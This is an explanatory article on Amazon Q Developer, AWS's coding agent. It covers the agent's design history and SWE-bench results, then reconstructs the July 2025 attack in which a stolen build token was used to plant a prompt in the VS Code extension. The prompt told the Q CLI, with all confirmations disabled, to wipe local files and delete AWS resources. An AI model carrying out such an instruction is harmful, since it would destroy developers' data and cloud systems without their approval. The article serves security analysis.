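# Amazon Q Developer: AWS's coding agent and the July 2025 compromise of its VS Code extension

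## Amazon's coding agent and its SWE-bench scores, 2022 to mid-2025

Amazon Q Developer is the AI coding assistant of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It suggests code, answers questions about AWS and works as a coding agent, meaning a large language model (LLM) that can read and edit files and run commands to complete a software task. It is known mainly for the leading scores AWS repeatedly announced for it on SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, and for a security compromise in July 2025. An attacker got a prompt ordering the deletion of files and cloud resources into an official release of its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). AWS says an error in the injected code kept the prompt from working. AWS is now retiring Amazon Q Developer in favour of a newer product, Kiro.

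Programmers keep a project's code and its change history in a repository, often on the website GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that the maintainers can accept or refuse, and anyone may submit one to a public repository. Many projects run an automated build, which compiles and tests the code, whenever someone proposes or accepts a change. A program that acts on a repository identifies itself with a credential called an access token. Anyone who holds a token with write permission can change the code. An editor extension is an add-on for a code editor, which its maker updates by publishing new releases. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with the steps between repository and release and can reach everyone who trusts the maker.

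### From code suggestions to an agent

Amazon Q Developer began as Amazon CodeWhisperer, a tool that only suggested code. AWS (2022) announced the preview on 23 June 2022. The tool used a developer's existing comments and code to recommend what might come next, in Java, JavaScript or Python. It became generally available in April 2023, according to AWS's *2023 CodeWhisperer Year in Review*. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Q Developer User Guide* shows that AWS introduced the Amazon Q name in November 2023 with the preview of a chat assistant. On 30 April 2024, it merged CodeWhisperer into Amazon Q Developer and made the combined product generally available, according to the same document.

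The April 2024 launch also included the first agent. A developer typed /dev in the editor's chat window and described a feature, such as the "add to favorites" button for a social app in AWS's press release. The agent analysed the existing code, drew up a plan that the developer could correct, and then changed every file the plan required. A related agent upgraded old applications to newer versions of Java. AWS reported that five of its employees had used it to move more than 1,000 production applications from Java 8 to Java 17 in two days. In December 2024 AWS added commands for writing unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code), writing documentation and reviewing code. From 31 January 2025 the /dev agent could also build and test its own code and correct errors before the developer saw the result. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer agent now runs builds and tests* (2025) describes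 a configuration file that let developers control which commands the agent ran.

AWS next released an agent that ran directly on the developer's machine. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer announces a new CLI agent within the command line* (2025), dated 6 March, introduced it in the Q CLI, the command-line version of the product, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic as the underlying model. The Q CLI had existed for more than a year, but it had mostly completed commands and given users instructions, which the new agent could carry out itself. On 1 May 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer announces a new agentic coding experience in the IDE* (2025) introduced the same way of working in the editor, as agentic chat (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with the surrounding tools). It was available first in VS Code, and in the other supported editors by 5 June. In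 the same weeks, AWS let both versions use MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

By July 2025, the name Amazon Q Developer covered inline suggestions, the /dev agent that returned proposed changes for review, and two agents that acted on local files during the conversation.

### What the agent may do on a developer's machine

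AWS's *A lightning fast, new agentic coding experience* illustrates the Q CLI agent's reach. Its author, an AWS employee, asked for a web application to collect talk proposals. The agent ran the same installation and version-control commands a person would have typed, then wrote the files. The author next asked it to save the proposals in an existing database table, but did not remember which AWS region held the table. The agent searched one region without success, then found the table in a second. It could do this because it used the AWS command-line program already on the laptop, which gave it the same access to the cloud account as the author. The author mentions in passing that confirmations were switched off for the demonstration.

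The Q CLI acts through a short list of tools, each with its own permission. AWS's *Built-in Tools* lists four that are relevant here: fs_read, which reads files; fs_write, which creates and edits them; execute_bash, which runs shell commands; and use_aws, which makes calls to AWS services. By default, the agent reads files without asking but must ask the user before using the other three tools. Users can allow or forbid particular commands, folders or cloud services, and the program checks the forbidden list before the allowed one. Since April 2025, users have also been able to change permissions during a session.

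The same shell tool runs a command that lists a folder and a command that erases it. Unless the user has set up rules, the confirmation prompt is the only point at which anyone distinguishes between them.

Agentic chat in the editor has different approval rules. It is on by default and changes files directly, then shows the user the differences and an undo button, according to AWS's *Chatting with Amazon Q Developer about code*. The agent usually suggests shell commands, but it runs some without asking when it rates them as low-risk. AWS's *Intelligent coding at your fingertips* shows the ordinary case, in which the user must click to run or reject a command, even for a request to list the author's storage buckets.

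The Q CLI has two options that, used together, let the agent run without asking the user for permission. The --trust-all-tools option grants every tool permission in advance, and --no-interactive makes the program answer a single prompt and print the response. Using --no-interactive alone is fairly harmless, because the run fails if it needs permission for a tool, according to the program's help text, which jsamuel1 copied into the GitHub issue *Update script for latest q cli releases*. People who want the agent to work inside a script therefore tend to set both options, and a Kiro Community guide gives that pair when explaining whether a non-interactive mode exists. jsamuel1 planned to use a narrower option that trusts only the tools on a list, though the list included the shell.

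When both confirmation-skipping options are set, the Q CLI runs the commands the model chooses without asking a person to approve them. The prompt is an ordinary command-line argument, so any program that can start the Q CLI can supply one.

AWS's current documentation for Kiro, whose command-line tool is the renamed Q CLI, warns that working this way is risky. Kiro's *Security considerations* says that an agent asked to "clean up old files" might delete important configuration, and that one asked to optimise rented servers might shut down ones in use. It advises users never to trust all tools in production or near sensitive data, to back up first, and to use cloud credentials with minimal permissions. It also says users are responsible for everything the agent does. According to Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*, the terminal interface now shows a warning that users must acknowledge before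 all tools become trusted.

### How the agent's design changed

The SWE-bench scores are for a different part of the product, the /dev agent, which took a task and returned a proposed change. Two principal scientists on the team, Giovanni Zappella and Laurent Callot, described its successive designs at AWS's yearly conference, re:Invent, in 2025. Kazuya posted a machine-generated transcript of their talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

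Their earliest system used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component selected files and passed them to the LLM, which made the changes. It did badly, and the search was the most worrying part. Zappella measured this by recall, the share of the relevant files that the search finds. At a recall of 50%, half of the files that need changing never reach the model. A real project may have thousands of files, but the team had not run into this problem on older tests such as HumanEval, where the model completes a single Python function from its opening.

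The version that AWS launched in spring 2024 replaced the single search with a fixed sequence of steps. AWS's *Reimagining software development with the Amazon Q Developer Agent* sets them out:

1. The system turns the repository's folders and file names into a structured list, and the LLM picks the files that look relevant.
2. From those files and the request, the LLM writes a plan, which the developer approves or corrects.
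3. A parser converts each code file into a compact tree of its parts, and the LLM uses the trees to mark the lines that need to change.
4. The LLM rewrites those sections, and an ordinary program compares old and new text to produce the patch, the list of changed lines.

The team designed the last step this way because models had been trained on far more code than patches. The model wrote the code, and conventional software handled the bookkeeping. Zappella describes the sequence slightly differently, including a second round in which the LLM discards irrelevant files. He said the whole process took four LLM calls and performed roughly ten times as well as the earlier system. Its weakness was its fixed order, since a person fixing a bug may want to reproduce it first, while a person starting a new project has nothing to reproduce.

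In September 2024 AWS replaced the sequence with a loop in which the LLM chose a tool, saw the result and chose again until it determined that the work was finished and produced a patch. The tools came from a framework called textcode, in effect a text-only code editor. AWS's *Reinventing the Amazon Q Developer agent for software development* lists opening and closing files, finding and replacing code, undoing changes, and selecting which code to keep in view. Selecting code mattered because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant code leaves less room for the rest. The developer still reviewed the patch before it went into the project.

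The loop had a limit that better tools did not remove. Models of the time were poor at correcting themselves, even with feedback, and wrote weak tests. Once newer models could write useful ones, the team let the agent run its code, in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from the developer's machine. Zappella was blunt about why: nobody wants an agent built on a stochastic model, with an internet connection, running whatever code it happens to generate. (The Q CLI, which he placed in the other family of agents, the interactive companions, ran its commands on the user's own computer and had the confirmation prompt instead.)

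A sandbox also made it easy to try more than once. The system could run the agent three times on the same problem to produce three candidate patches. It then ran the project's existing tests, discarded patches that broke something that had worked, and used an LLM-based method to choose among the rest. It did not use the benchmark's grading tests in this step. A single attempt by the new agent solved 51% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of the benchmark, and choosing among three candidates added about four percentage points. Special tools for planning and reasoning later added another four or five.

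Those steps bring the total to about 60%, roughly six points below the 66% that AWS announced in April 2025. The difference might come from more candidates per task or a stronger model, but neither the talk nor the announcement gives a breakdown.

### The SWE-bench results

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of real open-source projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue that a developer fixed, usually adding unit tests to prove the fix worked. The benchmark removes the fix and keeps the tests. The agent gets the repository and the text of the issue and has to change the code. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass, so even a near miss is a failure. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Zappella conceded that tests may miss errors but thought the result was fairly well correlated with code quality.

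The full set has over 2,000 tasks from 12 Python projects. Some can't be solved fairly because the issue leaves out something the tests require. To address this, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, a subset of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers did the reviewing, with three assigned to each task. *Amazon Q Developer enhances AI capabilities*, in the trade publication Baseline, wrongly credits OpenAI with SWE-bench itself, which was created by academic researchers led from Princeton University.

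AWS reported the following results for the /dev agent, the last of them in *Amazon Q Developer releases state of the art agent for feature development* (2025).

| Version | SWE-bench, full set | SWE-bench Verified | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 13.82% | 25.6% | 20.33% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection |
| September 2024 | 19.75% | 38.8% | |
| December 2024 | | First place claimed, no score given | |
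| April 2025 | | 66% | 49% on SWT-Bench Verified |

The 25.6% must be a later measurement of the spring version, since SWE-bench Verified did not exist before August. SWT-Bench, in the last row, requires the system to write tests that expose the reported bug rather than fix it. The 51% and 55% that Zappella gave for the sandboxed agent fall between the September and April figures, and one of them may well be the missing December score.

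AWS presented the September update as resolving "51% more tasks", and trade press articles, including Rama's *Amazon Q Developer Agent Gets More Autonomous*, repeated the phrase. It is correct, but easy to misread as a score or as a gain of 51 percentage points. The agent's score rose from 25.6% to 38.8% of 500 tasks, or from 128 tasks to 194. The additional 66 tasks are about 51% of 128. The gain was 13.2 percentage points, and 306 tasks remained unsolved. On the full set, the equivalent claim of 43% more tasks comes from a rise of just under six percentage points.

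It is less clear how well these scores describe the product. AWS ran the agent and submitted the results itself. For the September version it also published the agent's logs, which the leaderboard had begun to require, so outsiders could see how the agent reached its answers. A larger problem is that each score measures a whole system, and the LLM inside it may contribute more than anything AWS built. When AWS advertised Claude Sonnet 4 in the Q CLI in mid-2025, it cited the model's own SWE-bench score of 72.7%, higher than the 66% AWS's specialised agent had scored a few weeks before. Callot similarly said at re:Invent that dedicated tools for navigating code had made all the difference a year or a year and a half earlier but were now irrelevant, because models had become so good with the standard tools that developers use. Candidate selection also complicates comparison, since some systems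 make several attempts and submit the best one, while others try once.

AWS was fairly open about SWE-bench's faults. In June 2024, while celebrating first place on the benchmark, it reported testing whether models had memorised its contents. Its researchers gave several popular models the beginning of an issue description and asked for the next sentence. A model should struggle to supply that sentence unless it has seen the text before. Recent models showed signs of having trained on the benchmark, and AWS recommended testing agents on private code instead.

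On 23 April 2025, two days after announcing the 66% score, AWS published *Amazon introduces SWE-PolyBench, a multilingual benchmark for AI Coding Agents*. It criticises SWE-bench, and the Verified subset in particular, for containing only Python and mostly bug fixes, with over 45% of the tasks from a single project, the web framework Django. An agent could therefore score very well by being good at Django. SWE-PolyBench had 2,110 tasks from 21 repositories, mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript, and measured whether an agent found the right files and functions as well as whether the tests passed. AWS tested three open-source agents on it, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best average pass rates were 13.8% on bug fixes, 15.1% on new features and 16.1% on restructuring existing code. All three agents did best in Python and did worse when a task required changes to three or more files.

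That last finding matters for users, judging by Callot's description of them. A SWE-bench task typically requires changing one file and describes the problem clearly in over 1,000 characters. AWS's customers often needed changes in three, five or ten files and asked for them in fewer than 100 characters. The 66% score is good evidence that the agent could fix well-described bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it could do the work customers brought to it.

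By late 2026 all of these scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, recommends abandoning the subset. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI checked whether the tasks that models kept failing were hard or broken. It reviewed 27.6% of the set and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, well above the error rate of 5 to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, had estimated earlier. OpenAI also objected, as AWS had in 2024, that models had seen the problems and their solutions in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

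Developers have been moving to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four languages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, attributes the move to models approaching the ceiling of the older test. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

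## How the destructive prompt got into a release, 13 to 19 July 2025

In July 2025, the attacker got in through the process AWS uses to build and release the extension, and needed the agent only at the end, to do the deleting. Outsiders know about the attack from two AWS security bulletins, public GitHub records and the attacker, whose claims first appeared in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Only AWS has explained how the attacker stole the credential, and it gives no date for the theft. The GitHub records give the times of releases and commits (saved changes to the code) to the second. The attacker's statements are the weakest evidence, and some are uncorroborated.

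### The token in the build machine's memory

AWS builds and tests the extension with CodeBuild, its own automated build service. CodeBuild needs a credential for the GitHub repository to fetch the code and to set up webhooks, the automatic messages GitHub sends when there is something to build. According to *CodeBreach*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, this credential is held in the build environment's memory by default.

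A build also runs code that the contributor wrote. The build instructions are files in the repository, so a pull request can change them, and most build tools let anyone who controls the source run any program on the build machine. If a project automatically builds pull requests from strangers, strangers can run their own programs on the machine that holds the repository's credential. According to an AWS (2025) bulletin of 25 July, the build runs the submitted code, which extracts the access token from a dump of the machine's memory. Wiz notes that attackers had used a similar technique before, in a supply-chain attack involving tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub's build service.

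AWS found that an attacker had done this to two of its repositories, the AWS SDK for .NET and the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code. The Toolkit repository also holds the Amazon Q extension's code.

The attacker's token gave write access to the extension's public code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped" and says the attacker used it to commit malicious code, which then went into a release automatically. The bulletins do not give the token's full permissions. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, asked whether it covered one repository or all of AWS's GitHub organisation, a question included in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*.

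The attacker's version fits this outline but adds details that nobody has confirmed. They told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request at the end of June, from "a random account with no existing access", and had received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS confirms a token with write permission, which is less than administrator rights. Bargury looked for the pull request in GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. On his site, mbgsec (2025), he reported that lkmanka58, the account behind the later commits, had not touched the repository in June. This does not rule out the pull request, because he searched for only one account name and the attacker could have used another.

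The pull request that took the token remains unidentified. According to The Stack, an attacker can hide the traces of such an attack by opening a harmless-looking pull request, adding the malicious commit, waiting for the build to run and then rewriting the branch to remove the commit. Whether this attacker did so is unknown. A follow-up post on mbgsec reports that on 13 June lkmanka58 had created a repository named after CodeWhisperer and used it to try to get access to an AWS account. Bargury looked at the code a day before it and the lkmanka58 account disappeared. The repository suggests an interest in the product a month before the attack, but it does not show how the attacker got the token.

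### Amazon did not have to approve anything

Many people heard a simpler story, in which a stranger submitted a malicious pull request and Amazon accepted it. On the day the news broke, before AWS had explained the theft, the AWS commentator Corey Quinn wrote in his newsletter Last Week in AWS: "A hacker submitted a PR. It got merged." A week later, five days after AWS's explanation, the opinion column *Amazon's AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) still said that Amazon had approved the request without spotting the commands.

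According to AWS, the pull request started a build without needing a reviewer's approval, and the attacker would have obtained the token even if maintainers had rejected the request. The attacker then used the token to commit the destructive code. In the attacker's own account, as 404 Media first reported it, the malicious code also came after the pull request, so later retellings seem to have added the claim that the pull request was merged.

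Under the corrected account, AWS could have protected the token by refusing to build strangers' code automatically, but not by reviewing pull requests more carefully. If the token had lacked write permission, its theft would have been nearly harmless. Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the software security company Chainguard, told The Stack that other controls might also have stopped the attack: rules restricting who may change important branches, a requirement for signed commits, or credentials that expire quickly.

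AWS still failed to catch the attacker's change, which sat on the main branch for four days before AWS released it.

### The commits of 13 July

Most of the detail about the commits comes from Bargury's reconstruction, which his company also published through Zenity Labs as *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. GH Archive preserves commit identifiers, and GitHub usually still shows a commit to anyone who has its identifier, even after someone deletes the branch or tag (a label attached to a particular commit) that led to it. Bargury could therefore read code that was no longer visible in the repository.

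| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late June | A pull request yields credentials | Attacker's word |
| No date given | The attacker takes the token from a build | AWS |
| 13 July, 19:26 | A commit under another account's name adds a backup file, apparently harmless | GitHub records |
| 13 July, 19:41 | An AWS automation account creates the tag "stability" | GitHub records |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the prompt into the backup file | GitHub records |
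| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 changes the packaging script on the main branch | GitHub records; AWS confirms that the attacker committed code |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Version 1.84.0 comes out | GitHub records; AWS confirms that it contained the code |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request reverses the change to the script | GitHub records |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Version 1.85.0 comes out | GitHub records; AWS confirms the release but gives no date |

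The backup file was a copy of one of the extension's source files. At 20:10 lkmanka58 edited it, replacing what looked like a leftover debugging command with one that would start the Q CLI and give it the destructive prompt. The commit's description was "Shut it down". The change had no effect on its own because the extension did not use the backup file.

Twenty minutes later, a change connected the two by adding lines to the packaging script, which turns source code into the file that users install. The new lines made the script fetch the backup file from the "stability" tag and write it over the extension's real source file just before packaging, but only when it was preparing a production release.

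This division kept the prompt off the main branch, so anyone reading the extension's source code there, or searching it for suspicious text, would have found the clean version. Because the download ran only in production builds, a test build packaged the clean file and could pass every check without anyone having tested the code that AWS was about to ship. Only the production package differed from the source code on the main branch.

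The download instruction was visible in the code, and mbgsec confirms its presence by comparing versions 1.83.0 and 1.84.0. The attacker disguised the commit that added it by copying the description and author date of a genuine commit about inline code suggestions, which had nothing to do with packaging. A reader skimming the list of changes would have seen a routine fix and would have had to open the commit to find that it changed a different part of the project.

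The account that made the genuine commit is also named on the original backup file. This is not evidence against the account's owner, because Git, the system that records the changes, lets whoever makes a commit fill in the author's name and date, and Bargury found nothing harmful in the file as first added. In his first post, he asked whether the owner was a bystander whose work the attacker had used as cover. He later told The Stack that the attacker had taken over a file "created by someone else" and impersonated a harmless commit.

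The tag is harder to explain, because AWS's automation account created it half an hour before the prompt existed, and a tag normally stays on its original commit. Someone presumably moved it afterwards, but the log entry has no commit identifier to confirm this. Bargury first thought a person had triggered the automation by hand. The stolen token may have belonged to the automation account, which would explain why the account's name appears, but AWS has not said whose token it was.

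Bargury considers the attacker sophisticated, despite the crude prompt and some public ranting about Amazon Q. The commits support his view at least on preparation, since whoever wrote them understood AWS's packaging script and knew how to avoid its tests. He also thinks the attacker waited for a Sunday. 13 July was a Sunday, but one date is weak evidence that the timing was planned.

### About 31 hours as the latest version

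Version 1.84.0 came out on 17 July, almost exactly four days after the change to the packaging script. The removal began the next day. Three people reviewed the pull request that took out the download instruction, and mbgsec found this unusual after looking at the requests before and after it. Version 1.85.0 followed about four and a half hours later, a little over 31 hours after version 1.84.0.

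Release records show that AWS released the clean version, 1.85.0, on 19 July, but many reports date it five days later. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that AWS released 1.85.0 the next day. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* repeats the date, crediting the site that published Toulas's report. The mistake is understandable because AWS first published its bulletin on the evening of 23 July, Pacific time, and listed the new version as the last step of its response without dating it. AWS had therefore removed the code and replaced the extension more than four days before it published anything about the attack.

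CyberInsider has the right date but wrongly says that the bad version was available for at least 48 hours before its replacement. The timestamps show that 1.84.0 was the latest version for 31 hours. Exposure could last longer, because anyone who had installed it and did not update still had the malicious code. AWS therefore told users to stop using every copy, including versions that other developers had built from it.

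### What the prompt was meant to do

The injected code ran when the extension started inside VS Code, according to Amazon's description of the flaw in GCVE (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities. The code was supposed to start the Q CLI and pass it the prompt, with both confirmation-skipping options set. AWS says a syntax error made the call fail, though how much of the code ran was later disputed.

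The prompt told the agent to return the machine to a "near-factory state". According to Last Week in AWS, the agent was to start with the user's files, including the home directory, but leave hidden files alone. It was then to look for AWS profiles, the saved settings a developer's computer uses to access cloud accounts, and use them to shut down servers, empty storage and delete user accounts. It was to record its deletions in a log on the same machine.

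A wiper, a program that destroys data, normally contains the code that does the damage. Here the attacker supplied a short piece of code to start an agent, and instructions in English. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes the prompt as asking the agent to produce the wiping commands itself. The attacker did not need to know where a victim kept files or what the victim ran in the cloud, because the agent could find out. Relying on an agent also made the result uncertain. The model might have refused, or made a mistake and stopped halfway, and two victims might have lost different things.

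The case is often called prompt injection, which usually means that an AI system reads some text while working, such as a web page, and wrongly follows it as an instruction. Here, the injected code would have passed the prompt directly to the Q CLI as the user's own request. Teaching a model to distrust text in the files it reads would not obviously have helped, because this text would have arrived where the user's instructions normally do. The model could still have judged the request dangerous, but with confirmations off, nobody would have been asked to approve its actions.

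The extension put a user at risk only if the Q CLI, a separate program, was on the same machine, in a place where the injected code could start it. The user would also have had to be signed in to the CLI, since the agent depends on a model that runs on AWS's servers. Deleting local files required only the user's ordinary permissions. Reaching the cloud required working AWS credentials on the machine, and the possible damage there depended on what those credentials allowed, from read-only access to a test account to administrator rights over a company's live systems.

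These conditions make the largest figures in the coverage misleading. Toulas reports that the extension had nearly a million installs, and *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) repeats speculation that a working prompt might have put a million developers at risk. An install count doesn't show how many copies updated to 1.84.0 or how many users also had the Q CLI. Wiz also omits the need for the Q CLI when it describes the code as designed to delete all files wherever the extension was installed. The number of people who met every condition is unknown, but it was probably much smaller than a million. They would have included developers who used Amazon's agent on the command line and managed AWS accounts from the same computer, who were among the people the attack could hurt most.

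## What was disclosed and what remains disputed

AWS released the clean version of the extension, 1.85.0, on 19 July 2025 and did not tell users why. Corey Quinn complained in Last Week in AWS that the compromised version had vanished from Microsoft's extension marketplace with no changelog note or security advisory. The public learned of the compromise at about 14:00 UTC on 23 July, when 404 Media published the attacker's account.

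AWS first replied through its spokespeople. In a statement that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*, they described "an attempt to exploit a known issue" in two repositories and denied any effect on customer resources. They suggested installing version 1.85.0 "as an added precaution".

AWS published the first version of its security bulletin that evening, about eleven hours after the story. It wrote that researchers had reported an attempted and "potentially unapproved" change to the code, and that the issue had not affected any end users. AWS listed 1.84.0 as the affected version but did not say that the release had contained malicious code. A reader could easily have concluded that AWS had caught the change in time.

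On the evening of 25 July, AWS replaced that text with an acknowledgement that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. It said a syntax error had stopped the code from working. AWS wanted every copy of 1.84.0 out of use, so updating was no longer just a precaution. In a second bulletin published at the same time, it explained how the token was stolen and thanked researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering.

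AWS's two accounts differ slightly on how it found out. On 23 July it said that researchers had reported the change to the extension. Two days later it said that they had reported the flaw in CodeBuild, and that its own investigation then found an attacker using it. Quinn had assumed that AWS acted only because a reporter asked questions. The credit to the researchers and the removal of the code five days before the story make that less likely. AWS has not said when the researchers contacted it, so it is unclear how long it had known about the "known issue" in its statement.

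Critics objected most to the delay. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* points out that a prompt advisory is standard practice and would have let customers check their computers right away. AWS's spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record, and a former AWS manager thought the silence was arguably worse than the malicious code. After several conversations with AWS, Quinn wrote in a later issue of Last Week in AWS that the communication was by far the worst part of the affair and that the bulletin, even after its update, was unfair to AWS's very capable security teams.

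AWS may have wanted to keep the CodeBuild flaw quiet until it had protections ready, since the flaw also affected its customers. That would justify holding back the explanation of the theft, but not leaving people on 1.84.0 without a warning, because AWS could have told them to update without mentioning CodeBuild.

The other complaint was about evidence removed from GitHub. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting public evidence, including pull requests and other activity by the attacker. Koi, a company that monitors software extensions, objected that AWS had deleted the pull request behind the malicious commit, and with it any record of who had approved the change. But the attacker committed the code directly with the stolen token, so there may never have been an approval. The important record would be the pull request the attacker used to steal the token. AWS may have had ordinary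 reasons for deleting material, such as removing abusive posts and working attack code from public view, but its bulletins don't mention deletions.

### Did the code run?

Taken literally, the published accounts conflict on whether the malicious code executed. AWS wrote that it was "unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". Wiz agreed that the payload failed, and blamed a typo, but wrote that it "did execute on end users' machines". The Stack also reported signs of the prompt executing on customers' machines.

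The incident's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) largely reconciles the accounts from Wiz, AWS and The Stack. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the injected code runs when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the Q CLI. The Q CLI would then have passed the prompt to a model. On this description, the injected code ran and failed on users' machines, and the prompt never reached a model. Wiz is then right about the injected code, and AWS is right that the prompt never took effect. The Stack's report also fits if people saw the failed attempt to start the Q CLI.

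The code that Koi published supports this reading. In it, a function in the extension's start-up code passes the operating system a command containing the prompt, then continues the normal start-up. A syntax error in the extension's own code would normally have stopped AWS from packaging the extension or stopped it from starting. The error was therefore probably in the command, which nothing would have checked until the code tried to run it. This is an inference, because AWS has not published the exact error, but anyone who kept a copy of version 1.84.0 could test it.

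Some early coverage added to the confusion by reporting that the extension did not work. Koi reasonably asked why AWS would keep distributing a broken product. In its rewritten bulletin, AWS describes only the injected code as failing.

Amazon rated CVE-2025-8217 at 5.1 out of 10, or medium, on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. NVD has not added its own score. Amazon's score reflects a low effect on the integrity of the user's machine and no effect on confidentiality, availability or other systems. That is fair for code that starts and fails, but a working version could have deleted files and cloud servers and would have scored much higher. The score does not cover the flaw in CodeBuild. AWS cites the same CVE number in its CodeBuild bulletin, and The Stack took it to refer to that flaw, but the NVD entry describes only the malicious code in the extension.

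### Was the failure deliberate?

The attacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "AI" security theatre. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), they called the payload "a wiper designed to be defective", planted to see whether Amazon would publicly own up.

Some evidence supports this. The attacker called the payload defective two days before AWS mentioned a syntax error, and The Stack considers the error "likely intentional". With write access to AWS's developer tools, the attacker could also have planted a backdoor, a hidden way into users' machines. Bargury was struck that such a careful attacker had used the access "to create a scene".

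But the attacker could have learned of the failure by waiting. Version 1.84.0 had been out for nearly six days when the story appeared, and a working wiper would probably have made news well before that. The attacker also had an obvious reason to prefer being known for a warning rather than a failed attempt at destruction. It is also plausible that the failure was a mistake, since the attacker could have tried the command on their own computer but could not easily have tested the finished package before AWS released it.

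Security was not the only grievance. On the morning of 13 July, hours before the first commit, lkmanka58 complained on the extension's GitHub page that Amazon Q was deceptive and its functions fake, without mentioning security. According to Zenity Labs, the same account posted in Turkish eight days later that the code agent was always malfunctioning, and promised evidence of "invisible errors". These posts suggest someone angry with the product, which is compatible with either explanation. Only the attacker's word supports the claim that they broke the payload on purpose.

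### Could AWS know that nobody was harmed?

Quinn argued that AWS could not confidently say that nothing had happened, because the log of deletions would have been on the victim's own machine. AWS would have had to search the temporary files of everyone who ran version 1.84.0, he wrote.

He wrote this on 23 July, when AWS had given no reason for its confidence. Two days later, AWS gave its reason, saying it had inspected the code and found that it could not work. If the error was in the command itself, the attack should have failed on every machine, and AWS would not need anyone's log to know that. But Windows, macOS and Linux don't all read commands by the same rules, so outsiders can't judge whether the error mattered on all of them until they know what it was.

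AWS may also have had evidence on its servers, where a prompt that got through would have produced requests to the model. AWS has not said whether it looked for those requests. Still, the defect answers most of Quinn's objection, and neither he nor Koi identifies a machine that lost files.

The first bulletin's broader claim that the issue had not affected end users is harder to defend, because AWS had delivered malicious code to users and the code ran when they started the extension.

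AWS has not published how many people received version 1.84.0. Quinn mentions 950,000 installs and SC Media more than 964,000, but SC Media's number comes from the marketplace page and is the total for all versions since Amazon first listed the extension. It presumably includes many copies that people had since removed. TechSpot's *Amazon's AI coding assistant exposed nearly 1 million users* nevertheless reports that 1.84.0 went out to nearly one million users. Many copies could still have updated to 1.84.0, because VS Code updates extensions in the background, as Koi points out.

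### Was AI the problem?

Matt Moore of Chainguard told The Stack that the incident was a credential leak that led to a supply-chain attack, and that AI was "the bait" rather than the problem. Nick Frichette of the monitoring company Datadog similarly said that companies should check who can submit pull requests and what runs automatically when one is submitted.

Companies that sell security for agents and extensions attributed a larger role to AI. Koi argues that an ordinary malicious extension is fairly predictable because it can do only what its author programmed, while an agent can work out its own steps on each machine and immediately use any credentials it finds. Bargury told SC Media that coding agents "run privileged on your laptop and you are not in control".

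A plain-language instruction might also get past a scanner that looks for dangerous commands, because it doesn't have to contain any. But the attacker's instruction named specific AWS commands, so a simple text search of the file containing it could have found it.

The injected code supports Moore on the main point. The function meant to start the Q CLI can run any command, so the attacker could have deleted a home directory with one line of ordinary script. That script would have worked without the Q CLI, a sign-in to Amazon's service or a model that might refuse. A script could also have gone through a victim's AWS accounts, although writing one that could handle whatever it found there would have taken more work.

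The other side has a better case on defence, because developers expect the Q CLI to run shell commands and make changes in AWS, so they might not notice destructive activity at first. Itay Ravia of Aim Security told SC Media that coding tools need guardrails that automatically detect destructive prompts, even when an extension is compromised. Here, the guardrail would have had to be in the Q CLI or the model, because the attacker's code was already running inside the extension.

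SC Media and others called the attack a prompt injection, though the prompt would have reached the Q CLI as the user's own request rather than in text the agent was reading. Amazon Q did have prompt-injection flaws in the strict sense. An AWS (2025) bulletin of 7 October describes problems that arise when an agent opens a malicious file during a chat session.

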